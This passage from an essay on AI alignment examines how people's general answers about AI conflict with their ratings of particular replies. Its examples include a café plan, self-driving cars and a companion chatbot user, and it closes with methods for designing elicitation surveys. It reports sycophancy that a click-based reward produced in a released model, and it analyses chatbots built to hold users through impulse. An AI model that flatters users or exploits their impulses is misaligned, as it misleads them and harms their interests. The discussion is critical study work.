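An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Say the main score gives a frank reply 8 and a flattering one 7, while the score based on users' clicks gives them 5 and 8. If the clicks count for 10% of the total, the frank reply wins:

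frank: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7
flattering: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1

If the company raises the weight it gives clicks to 30%, the flattering reply wins by 7.3 to 7.1, even though the users and the replies haven't changed.

OpenAI decided to release the model based on a trial that had the same weakness as the new score, because it also measured what users liked. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the staff who tried the model by hand were not told to look for it. Some of them worried more about a change in tone.

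OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night, a day before it began to withdraw the update. User feedback had helped cause the problem, and it also helped reveal it. The same person can click to approve a pleasant reply and complain about how the assistant behaves in general, because the click judges one reply and the complaint judges a pattern of behavior.

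OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking a release over sycophancy, even if users in a trial like the model. It also planned to let volunteers test some models early and comment on them directly, so that it would have their stated opinions as well as their clicks.

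## Which answers should guide alignment

When people's general answers about distant AI conflict with their judgments of particular replies, neither should always take priority. General answers are usually the better source for an AI system's aims and limits, while judgments of particular replies are better for working out how to apply them. If those judgments contradict an aim or limit itself, someone has to decide which to change, and needs more than people's answers to do so.

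Three examples separate the main positions:

- Someone says AI should tell people unwelcome truths, but when an assistant reviews their bad café plan, they prefer the reply that praises it.
- Most people in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys approved of a self-driving car that kills its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they were reluctant to buy one.
- Maya, an invented user, spends two hours every evening talking to a companion chatbot, which is designed to act like a friend. She enjoys it and rates it highly. She also thinks that nobody should spend their evenings like that, including her.

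Developers often treat alignment as satisfying preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes this approach, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preferentist", and lists its assumptions: preferences represent human values adequately, rationality means satisfying them as far as possible, and training on preference data is a sound way to make AI safe. But preferences can be prejudiced or self-defeating, so *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats them as evidence about what AI should do rather than as the final standard. If preferences were the standard, a developer would have no way to resolve the conflict between Maya's two answers. Treating them as evidence lets us ask what each answer is good evidence of.

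### Gaps that don't need resolving

People who want stricter limits on a superintelligence than on today's assistant are talking about two different systems, so developers can follow both answers. Developers need to resolve a gap only when both answers are about the same system and no single rule can satisfy them. This is true of the three examples above but not of most system effects.

A system effect can still cause trouble if people are wrong about how the systems differ. For example, if someone wants few limits on today's assistant because they think a chatbot can't change anyone's mind, evidence about flattery should make them reconsider.

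The other problem is where to draw the line. AI becomes more capable in steps, and a developer may carry a constitution over from one model to the next. People who want light rules for assistants and strict ones for superintelligence haven't said which rules should apply to the models in between. Basing a rule on a capability avoids some of this problem. For example, "Any system that can move a customer's money needs a person's approval" can apply to any model, and people can agree on it even if they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive.

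### The case for distant, general answers

1. People are sometimes drawn to things that they don't want on reflection.
2. When this happens, what they want on reflection is the better guide to what is good for them.
3. Answers about distant systems and general principles are closer to what people want on reflection.
4. These answers are also more stable and less self-interested, so they suit rules that bind everyone.
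5. Developers should therefore follow distant, general answers when the two kinds conflict.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, support the first premise with the example of a party host. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Always refilling whatever guests eat works well for salad but badly for chips.

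Their mathematical model applies this to online platforms by splitting each user into two selves. Whenever an item tempts the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise the far-sighted self decides whether to stay. In Maya's case, the items are exchanges with her chatbot. Let q be the chance, after each exchange, that her far-sighted self would still benefit from another, and p the chance that an exchange tempts her impulsive self. Let v be the value of a worthwhile exchange and W the value of whatever else she could be doing. On average,

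exchanges she wants = 1 / (1 − q)

exchanges she has = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

Suppose q is 0.9, v is 1.5 and W is 1, so Maya wants 10 exchanges. The table shows what happens as the company makes the chatbot more tempting.

| Chance that an exchange tempts her (p) | Exchanges she has | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
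| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

The far-sighted self also decides whether to open the app at all, so at 0.9 Maya would stop using it. Until then, the company would have seen her sessions get longer and might have concluded that she was getting happier. Longer sessions can also be good for her. If the company raised q to 0.95 by making the chatbot worth talking to for longer, and p stayed at 0.5, Maya would have 21 exchanges and a net benefit of 9.

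Kleinberg and colleagues assume the second premise when they count the far-sighted self's preferences as the person's actual ones, so their model can't establish it. The assumption is often reasonable, but reflection can go wrong too. Maya may disapprove of her evenings with the chatbot only because she would be embarrassed if her colleagues found out, even though the conversations relieve her loneliness. A defender of the premise can reply that her disapproval should count only if she would still disapprove after honestly considering what she gets from the chatbot. This makes the premise more plausible, but it also means that an answer gets its authority from the reflection behind it, and people can answer a question about the distant future without reflecting.

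Rogers and Bazerman's experiments lend some support to the third premise. People in them were more willing to back what they felt they should do if it would happen later. Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, has a less flattering explanation for this kind of result. In *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, he argues that people's thoughts have to both produce good decisions and impress others. Opinions about distant matters have few consequences for the people who hold them, so they are an easy way to look good. For example, people say they care about future generations but don't save money for them. *Near-Far Summary* adds that our ideals favour distant thinking. If so, asking people which of their answers reflects their ideals gives the distant one an unfair advantage.

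Hanson relies on construal level theory and suggests that near and distant thinking use different regions of the brain. The failed replications weaken that part of his argument. But however abstractly people think, they have a reason to give admirable answers whenever doing so requires no sacrifice. This applies equally to general questions about an assistant they will use tonight and about AI in 2056.

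Wanting to look good can also help when people choose a shared rule, because openly asking for a rule that favours yourself is embarrassing. But people may also support rules they don't intend to follow.

Hanson's other objection, in *Beware Far Values*, is that people neglect practical constraints when they answer questions about distant situations. He thinks people balance values against practicalities about right in everyday choices, such as when to leave work, but give values much more weight in distant ones. He sees no good reason for the difference, so he concludes that people overrate values in distant choices. These errors may roughly cancel out when people hold opposing values, but he thinks society ends up with too much of what nearly everyone values, such as medicine or education. Most people value honesty in AI, so his argument suggests that they will ask for too much of it, given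 its practical drawbacks.

Both steps of this argument are open to doubt. One of the blog's readers replied that there would be fewer addicts if people struck a good balance in near choices. There is also a reason to give values more weight in a general rule. A rule for an assistant covers millions of conversations whose details differ, so no single detail should decide it. But drawbacks that recur in every conversation should count. If checking facts makes every reply slower, people who support a fact-checking rule without knowing this have left out something important, and a better question would mention it.

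The claim in the fourth premise that these answers are more stable is only partly right. Most people in Kirk's study still endorsed their written instructions for AI two years later. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that comparing two actual replies can be more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. People may keep saying that AI should be "helpful" while changing their minds about what that means. Impartiality is a better reason to trust general answers. Someone considering self-driving cars in general has to think about pedestrians as well as passengers, while someone choosing a car thinks mostly about riding in it.

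This position works well for the café plan, since the assistant would be frank. It would have cars minimize casualties, but if people then refused to buy those cars, more people might die in ordinary crashes. It works badly for Maya on some evenings, because a chatbot that applied her general view would wind down the conversation after half an hour even if her father had died that morning.

### The case for near, concrete answers

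1. People judge best when they can see the details of a situation.
2. People who will live with the result have the most reason to judge carefully and the best claim to decide.
3. Near, concrete answers come from people who see the details and will live with the result.
4. Developers should therefore follow near, concrete answers when the two kinds conflict.

Hanson's *Beware Commitment* offers some indirect support for this position. People say they want to live up to their ideals, but they rarely sign contracts that would force them to, such as one that makes them pay if they don't lose weight. Hanson concludes that people talk as if they want their idealistic side in charge but act to keep their practical side in charge. This support is weak, because the same temptation that stops people from dieting could also stop them from signing.

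Impulses are the most obvious problem for the first premise. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack that would arrive a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. This was true whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Similarly, someone about to hear a verdict on their café plan can vividly imagine being hurt by criticism, but perhaps not being unable to pay the rent a year later.

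A defender can reply that the experiment doesn't show which workers were mistaken. Those who had just eaten may have forgotten what hunger feels like. Infante and colleagues point out that choosing a Mars bar need not be irrational, even if it is irrational for the time of day to affect the choice.

Flattery is a bigger problem because it affects what people believe. Seeing the details helps people judge tone and length much more than accuracy. Someone who reads two replies to their café plan can see which is kinder, but not which is right about rents in that street. In experiments on personal conflicts, people even rated flattering models as less biased.

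The second premise fails when the result also affects people who weren't asked. A buyer can choose a car that protects its passengers at some risk to pedestrians. An assistant that takes your side in a quarrel may please you but leave the other person without an apology. The premise is much stronger for private matters. Maya's evenings are mostly her own business, and a company that overrode her choices because of a general remark she once made would be treating her like a child.

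The third premise is false for much of the data developers use. Paid raters often judge replies to invented users, such as the owner of an imaginary café, so they see the details but don't live with the result. Real users are affected by the advice, but they mostly click before they find out how it worked.

Under this position, the assistant praises the café plan as long as people reward praise. Every buyer gets a protective car, although all of them would be safer if every car minimized casualties. Maya's chatbot keeps her talking, even when p is high and she would have been happier going to bed.

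### What people would want if they knew better

A third position is that AI should follow the preferences people would have if nothing distorted their judgment, rather than either kind of answer as it stands. Philosophers have long used a similar idea to define what is good for a person. Norlin (1995) reviews these full-information accounts, which hold that what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself if you fully understood your situation and the lives open to you.

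In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to superintelligence. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his words but wouldn't help him. In a sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to all of humanity. The AI would act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they want to be and had grown up further together, as far as those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky says that, unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%.

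The argument runs as follows:

1. Near and distant answers both contain mistakes caused by missing facts, haste or temptation.
2. Without these mistakes, each person would have one consistent set of preferences.
3. Those preferences have authority over what the person says now.
4. Someone can find out what they are.
5. AI should therefore follow them.

Infante and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that economists who try to remove mistakes from people's preferences are imagining an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The distinction psychologists often draw between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking doesn't show that such an agent exists. Automatic thinking evolved first, and reflective thinking may mostly assist it, so there is no reason to assume that reflection alone would produce a complete set of preferences.

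In one experiment, students could choose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received the mug as a gift and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Correcting this apparently irrational difference would require a true value for the mug, which the experiment doesn't provide.

They make the same point with Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They imagine a version of Joe with perfect information, intelligence and self-control, who knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. But there may be no fact about how Joe should weigh health against enjoyment. If so, this version of Joe can also pick whichever is more prominent without making a mistake.

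According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations come to mind. In some experiments, people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher rating. If people construct their answer about frank AI when asked, idealization may have no earlier preference to recover.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that corrected preferences make sense without an inner rational agent. He appeals to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, not the process that produced them. This avoids the dubious psychology, but consistency doesn't tell us which preferences to keep. Someone who values the mug at $3.12 in both situations is as consistent as someone who values it at $7.12 in both.

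The second premise does hold for some questions. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than necessary for identical electricity. Fred's mistake about the boxes is equally clear. Ghafouri and colleagues also think that people have some genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and when questions are reworded, and to predict behaviour and fit with related attitudes. So the premise works better as a claim about particular questions than as a claim about everything a person might want.

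Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what a person would want and "muddle" for cases where the person's wishes contradict each other. For example, someone who doesn't want a banana when given one, but complains when not given one, is muddled. He says the AI shouldn't guess when there is too much spread or muddle. This is sensible, but it leaves some of the hardest questions unanswered.

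The philosopher Connie Rosati disputes the third premise. Norlin reports her argument that a person's good must be connected with what that person cares about, and that the preferences of a fully informed self may lack that connection. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes her further objection that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, although people may have ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies that the ideals can count as part of what motivates a person. Maya's disapproval of her evenings would then count along with her enjoyment, but we would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

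Yudkowsky partly addresses Rosati's worry by considering how hard it would be to explain an idealized wish to the actual person. He calls this difficulty "distance", which is unrelated to psychological distance. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. When the distance is long, Yudkowsky gives the idealized self much more power to veto things than to demand them. Suppose our far wiser future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make everyone eat more of them.

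The fourth premise is the weakest in practice. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. Fumagalli (2025) defends such theories in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, but concedes that they face significant conceptual and practical challenges. Yudkowsky himself thinks that people helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because humans are bad at this kind of prediction and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He adds that different precautions apply to an AI. But today, people at AI companies would have to decide what counts as a mistake, and they may profit from some of the answers.

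Hanson has a related worry about extrapolated volition. He grants that it can't go wrong if it is defined as making no mistakes. But anyone building it would have to fill in many important details, and he expects them to do so in an idealistic mood. They would then neglect practical constraints, which is also his criticism of distant answers.

Of the three examples, the café plan suits this position best because it closely resembles Fred's boxes. Someone who learned that half the café's revenue would go to rent, and that the praise was empty, would probably be glad of the frank reply. The car is a harder case because passengers can know all the facts and still want to survive, so the conflict doesn't come from ignorance. Idealization changes their answer only if it makes them less selfish, and then the change comes from their wish to be better people rather than from better information.

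*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more practical test based on whether people still endorse the whole course of an interaction when they look back on it later. The company could wait six months and ask Maya, instead of guessing what an ideal version of her would think. But she would judge the past by the preferences she had by then. If the chatbot had gradually led her to prefer its company to that of her friends, she might endorse every evening she spent with it. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the answer depends on when you ask. An answer Maya gave before she started using the chatbot would be a useful check.

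### Revising principles and cases together

Reflective equilibrium, a method named by the philosopher John Rawls, also revises people's answers but doesn't need an ideal self. People compare their principles with their judgments about cases and adjust both until they agree. The argument for using it in alignment is:

1. People can be wrong about principles and about cases.
2. When a principle and a judgment about a case contradict each other, at least one of them has to change.
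3. People who consider the relevant facts and arguments, and change whichever they find less convincing, end up with better-justified views than they started with.
4. Alignment should therefore follow the views that people reach in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that, on the usual view, the judgments we start from should come from people who are reasonably well informed, aren't scared or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the result. The café planner is too nervous to meet this standard, the car buyer has a stake in the result, and someone answering a poll about AI in 2056 may not be well enough informed.

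These conditions don't favour general answers over particular ones. Rawls thought people have considered judgments at every level of generality. Someone may be surer that religious intolerance is wrong than of any verdict about a particular case. But Rawls called even such convictions "provisional fixed points", which people may give up if the arguments are good enough.

A narrow equilibrium only makes people's existing views consistent, while a wide one also tests those views against rival principles and background theories, including those from psychology and economics. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the wide version to language models. For the café plan, relevant background knowledge would include how flattery affects people's decisions.

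Suppose a researcher shows the café planner both their answers, that AI should be frank and that the flattering reply was better. The planner might realize that the frank reply was needlessly harsh and change the principle to "be frank, but start with what could work". Or they might realize that the praise had fooled them and withdraw their choice of the flattering reply. Either change would be an improvement, but a developer who had only one of the answers couldn't tell which was needed. Maya might similarly decide that one long conversation after a bad day is fine but the nightly habit isn't.

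The main objection is to the third premise, because people can make their views consistent and still be wrong. A bigot might bring every judgment into line with a bigoted principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even someone who meets all the conditions can confidently make a grossly mistaken judgment. The wide version makes the bigot face rival principles and the facts, which reduces this risk but can't remove it. It also doesn't guarantee agreement, since a cyclist and a taxi passenger may still want different cars after long reflection.

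Slovic's view that people construct preferences when asked is less of a problem for reflective equilibrium than for idealized preferences. Deliberation may well construct new preferences, but reflective equilibrium isn't meant to uncover existing ones. If people construct preferences when asked anyway, it's better that they do so calmly and with the facts than while reading a flattering response.

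The result then depends on who supplies the facts and arguments. *Justice After Identity* suggests that language models could help people reach wide reflective equilibrium, but it also warns about consensus that alignment itself produces. If one assistant guided millions of people through the same arguments, they might agree because of the assistant rather than because the arguments were good.

### A division of labour, and where it fails

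Few people have time to reconsider every answer they give. A more practical proposal is to use each kind of answer for what it does best:

1. General answers show which aims and limits people share, but not what these require in a particular case.
2. Case answers show what people want in a particular case, but not why, so they don't settle new cases.
3. Together they supply both a purpose and examples of what it means.
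4. General answers should therefore set an AI system's aims and limits, and case answers should settle how it applies them.

Caputo supports this with a comparison to law. He reports that telling a model to do what is "good for humanity" works surprisingly well, but leaves the model to interpret that phrase based on its training data. Cases alone are too specific to solve this, because any two are alike in countless ways and something has to show which similarities matter. In one research project he describes, legal experts explained what would change their minds about how an AI should respond to a request, such as whether children were involved. The researchers then used a language model to write new cases that varied these features, and asked members of the public to judge how an AI responded to them.

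Caputo suggests combining this with public input to a constitution. People would first choose principles and then decide sample cases that fall under them. If a case involved several principles, it would go to people who had chosen different ones. When they agreed on the outcome, the case could serve as a precedent even if they disagreed about the reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, two people might both want an assistant to mention the café's high rent, one because honesty matters to them and the other because they hate to see people lose money.

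People's judgments of specific replies are a good guide as long as they fill in the details of a principle. Honesty doesn't settle whether an assistant should mention a problem with a plan, such as the rent, first or last, or how bluntly, and people who look at actual replies can judge that well. But if raters keep choosing praise for bad plans, their choices don't show the assistant how to be honest. A developer who trains on those choices while keeping "be honest" in the constitution has in effect dropped the principle without telling anyone.

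Legal theory has no simple rule for such conflicts. Sunstein gives priority to convictions about particular cases. One of his examples is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed forced sterilization. Sunstein thinks Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned from a very general principle, the public welfare, without testing it against more specific ones. The conviction that forced sterilization is wrong should have counted against that principle.

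The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges should choose the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows them in the best moral light. He wanted judges to respect majority opinion in most matters, but much less when basic rights are at stake. In the 1960 survey about democratic principles, fewer than half of the voters would have let a Communist give a speech. The general principle of free speech should have outweighed their judgment about that speaker.

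So neither principles nor cases can always have priority. In both examples, however, the better answer protected the people who would have been worse off under the other one. This suggests asking, when a judgment contradicts a principle, whether people stand by the judgment once they see what the principle was for, and whether acting on it would leave them or someone else worse off. These questions won't settle every conflict, but they do distinguish the three examples.

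Most people who prefer praise for their café plan would probably not defend that preference once they knew the plan was bad, so honesty should stay the default. Some might say they know the rent is a problem and just want encouragement tonight. They would bear the consequences themselves, so an assistant could encourage them without pretending the plan is sound.

People's reluctance to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save pedestrians may well survive reflection, but pedestrians would bear the harm, so car buyers' preferences can't settle what the rule should be. Approval of the sacrifice can't settle it either, since participants were lukewarm about enforcing it by law and the rule might discourage people from buying safer cars. Better questions won't resolve this conflict between the interests of car buyers and pedestrians. It needs a political decision in which pedestrians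 have a say.

In Maya's case, both answers are her own and any harm falls mostly on her. The company profits from longer sessions, so it shouldn't treat her enjoyment as consent to them. It also shouldn't cut her off because of one disapproving remark. It could ask her during the day how long she wants to talk in the evenings, and remind her of her answer when the time comes. If she carries on past that point once, she may have had a bad day. If she does so every night and still says the next morning that she wishes she hadn't, the company has good reason to think that its chatbot appeals to her impulses more than it gives her what she wants on reflection.

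## How to design elicitation that takes distance into account

If people's general answers about AI differ from their ratings of particular replies, a team should find out why before it corrects for psychological distance. A single experiment can separate the effects of wording, system and date, although detecting an effect of date as small as the one in recent replications takes thousands of participants. If the general answers and the ratings still conflict, several methods can connect them. The most promising show people how a model would behave before they settle on a rule.

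### Separating wording, system and date

Take the question of whether AI should tell people unwelcome truths. Researchers could randomly divide people into four groups and have them rate from 0 to 100 how important it is for a system to do this. Two groups read about today's assistant, and the other two about a future system that manages the finances of thousands of firms without supervision. For each system, one group gets a general question and the other gets a case, in which someone is about to sign a lease on a café although the rent would eat more than half the takings. The averages here are invented:

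| System | General question | Café case |
|---|---|---|
| Today's assistant | 70 | 50 |
| Future system | 85 | 65 |

A developer may have only two of these numbers, the 85 from a poll about future AI and the 50 from judgments of today's assistant. It would be easy to blame distance for the whole gap of 35 points. With all four numbers, we can split it:

85 − 50 = (85 − 65) + (65 − 50) = 20 + 15

The wording accounts for 20 points and the system for 15. The difference can be split this way only because the wording has the same effect for both systems. If the future system had scored 75 in the café case, the wording would have changed the score by 10 points for that system and 20 for today's assistant. The team should then report all four averages instead of a single wording effect.

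The 15 points may still include a viewpoint effect. To isolate it, the team can tell some of the people who rate today's assistant that it will launch next week and others that it will launch next year. The team should also tell people who rate the powerful system that it will arrive next year. If today's assistant with the later launch date averages 72 on the general question and 52 on the café case, the date accounts for 2 of the 15 points and the system for the other 13.

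The café case can't represent all cases, since people's judgments vary so much from one use of AI to another. It would be better to write a dozen or more cases and give each person one at random. The case question should also ask for the same kind of rating as the general question. If one group rated importance and another chose between two replies, the groups would differ in task as well as wording. The team can ask for choices afterwards.

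Answers also change when nothing relevant has changed, and the team needs to know how often. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a study in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Six scenarios appeared twice in each of up to five sessions. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make people less likely to notice the repeats. The team could disguise a repeat of the café plan by changing the street name. If 15% of people switch between the frank and the flattering reply when only the street has changed, the same amount of switching after a change of date isn't evidence of a viewpoint effect.

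### How many people this takes

The difference between two group averages varies by chance from sample to sample. Measured in standard deviations, it typically varies by √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as this chance variation. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

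people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

If the standard deviation of the importance ratings is 25 points, the invented effects require these numbers:

| Effect | Points | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 20 | 0.8 | 25 |
| System | 13 | 0.52 | 58 |
| A conventionally small effect | 5 | 0.2 | 393 |
| Arrival date | 2 | 0.08 | 2,450 |

The 78-lab replication project found that time had an effect of 0.08 on how abstractly people described everyday activities. The effect on what people want from AI could be larger or smaller, but 0.08 is a reasonable figure for planning.

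Most value elicitation uses far fewer people. A team that splits 1,000 participants into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18. With 500 participants, the effect would have to be about 0.25 for the same chance. If the 1,000-person study found an effect of 0.08, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.04 to 0.20, so the team couldn't tell whether the date had any effect. It could still rule out a large effect, which may be all it needs to know.

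A survey of 4,900 people may be affordable. At $12 an hour, the rate participants earned in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a five-minute survey would cost about $4,900, before any recruitment fees. Testing whether the date matters more for general questions than for cases would take nearly 20,000 participants if that difference is also 0.08.

Asking everyone about both dates is cheaper. If the correlation between a person's two answers is r, then

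people in total ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r) / d²

If people's answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.7, about 740 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.08. But people who see both questions can guess that the study is testing the effect of the date, and may give the same answer twice to seem consistent. A sensible compromise is to randomize the order, measure the effect from everyone's first answer and use the second answer only as supporting evidence.

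A small viewpoint effect often won't change which values people rank highest. In the PRISM survey, helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and creativity 70. If a later date added 2 points to factuality alone, factuality would overtake helpfulness, but creativity would still be far behind both. A team that only wants to know the top values can therefore often ignore the date. The date matters more when a principle has to reach a cut-off, as in the 2023 public constitution. Wording can have a much larger effect, so a team should always check whether values rank in the same order for general questions and specific cases.

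### Asking for the reasons behind a choice

If people endorse frankness but prefer flattering replies, the team needs to know what those people were responding to. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a method that starts with a specific case and asks people which values matter in it. They tested it on a sample of 500 Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation.

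Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or when they had lived by the value behind it themselves. It summarized the interview as a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit.

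These cards are more specific than a word like "honesty" but more general than a verdict on one reply. Klingefjord and colleagues give examples of three cards that could all pass for honesty: one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, one about how the listener might misunderstand, and one about speaking authentically even when it's hard. An assistant following the first card might tell the café planner how uncertain its rent figures are, while one following the third would have more reason to say outright that the plan is bad.

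To link the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the second value ranked above the first in that context. This produced a network of 85 values and 100 links. In one part of it, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

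Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change sound like a gain in wisdom, so people may have agreed with a persuasive story rather than with the ranking. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Researchers could test for it by writing equally persuasive stories in which people change in the opposite direction. If participants also called those people wiser, the links would be weak evidence for the ranking.

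Participants also approved of values from other people's requests about as often as values from the request they had picked (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply beyond the original case. However, the software chose which values to show partly by how closely they resembled the participant's own, so people may have been recognizing what they had already said. The study also didn't train a model on the values, so it doesn't show whether they would produce replies that people want.

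A cheaper approach is to use reasons that people have already written down. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) shows why those reasons matter with a nonsense request, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" A rater preferred the longer of two replies, explaining that the shorter one was a little snarky and the longer one more open. A developer who had only the choice could have inferred the wrong principle, such as a preference for detail.

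Bell and colleagues combined such explanations with general statements from PRISM about how AI should behave. A language model turned each explanation or statement into candidate principles, software grouped similar ones, and the model summarized each group. For principles from explanations, the final score depended on how well they predicted raters' choices. That wasn't possible for the general statements, so Bell and colleagues scored those by how closely the statements in a group agreed.

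The two sources emphasized different things. The table shows how often each theme came up, based on a count of keywords.

| Theme | Explanations of choices | General statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Raters have little reason to mention fairness if both replies are fair, and these replies came from models that developers had already trained to behave well. The explanations and the statements also came from different datasets. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people stop caring about fairness when they see actual replies. Explanations of choices can show what is wrong with a current model but miss what people would object to if it changed.

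In a survey, 51 people compared a ten-principle constitution drawn from both sources with one that a language model had inferred from raters' choices alone. For their own use, 41 preferred the combined constitution and 10 preferred the other. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, they tended to agree with nearly every principle from either constitution, and the combined one had no advantage. People could notice that a constitution had no principle about false information only when they saw the whole list, so a team should ask people to approve the constitution as a whole. Bell and colleagues call their constitutions candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

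### OpenAI's rankings and criteria

OpenAI's 2025 public input project also worked back from choices to principles. Participants in 19 countries each ranked replies to between five and 20 requests and explained their rankings. A separate AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure partly reflects how the model interpreted the Spec, and the model's training had included data on human preferences.

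OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Spec closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher realized that people would want an assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but no researcher could read millions of people's explanations this carefully.

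Participants also judged each request in isolation. Someone could approve of an erotic story without having to think about children who might use the same product. OpenAI considered such risks later in internal reviews, where it adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. This is reasonable, but it means the company made the trade-offs instead of the participants.

For the 2026 successor, *CoVal*, Hitzig and colleagues collected around 15,000 usable criteria for good replies to 986 requests and made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. They tested the criteria on 982 people, who ranked new replies to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the reply that better met the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The crowd's combined ranking favored that reply more often, in about 75% of pairs, because averaging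 cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals.

A developer can learn more from the criteria than from the rankings alone. However, people wrote the criteria after ranking the replies, so some may be justifications that had little to do with the choice. Each set also applies to a single request, such as one about universal basic income. A team would still have to work out which general principle, if any, the criteria share, and then ask people whether they accept it.

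### Testing rules against cases

Another group of methods uses people's verdicts on many cases to write or apply rules. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose building a collection of judged cases for each subject. They tried this with legal advice in the project that Caputo describes, starting from 33 questions, many from an online forum. GPT-4 then varied the facts that 20 legal experts had picked out as important.

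In the final stage, members of the public rate five types of response, from a refusal to a specific answer. They rate how appropriate each response is to them, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. The two harm questions are about the same response and have nearly the same wording, so a team can compare what people accept for themselves with what they accept for others.

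Varying one fact at a time also helps a team find where a principle stops applying. In the café case, the planner could have already signed the lease or asked only for help with the menu. If people want frank criticism before the lease is signed but not afterwards, they may value honesty mainly when it can still change a decision. The weakness is that the possible cases are endless, and Feng and colleagues had not yet worked out how many judgments are enough. Their paper describes the process but doesn't test whether it improves a model.

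Developers can use judged cases as precedents. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) has people or models decide new cases by consulting relevant past ones instead of applying abstract guidelines. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) applies a similar idea to training, because models that learn safety only as a code of rules can become too strict. But there the model generates its own scenarios, which may teach it to reason about context but doesn't show what the public thinks of them.

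Some experimental evidence suggests that cases help groups agree on rules. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 68 students in two university courses write policies on using generative AI for coursework. They randomly split each course into two groups. One group's software let them propose cases, vote on them and link them to policies. The other group could only write, edit and discuss policies.

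| | Course 1, with cases | Course 1, without | Course 2, with cases | Course 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
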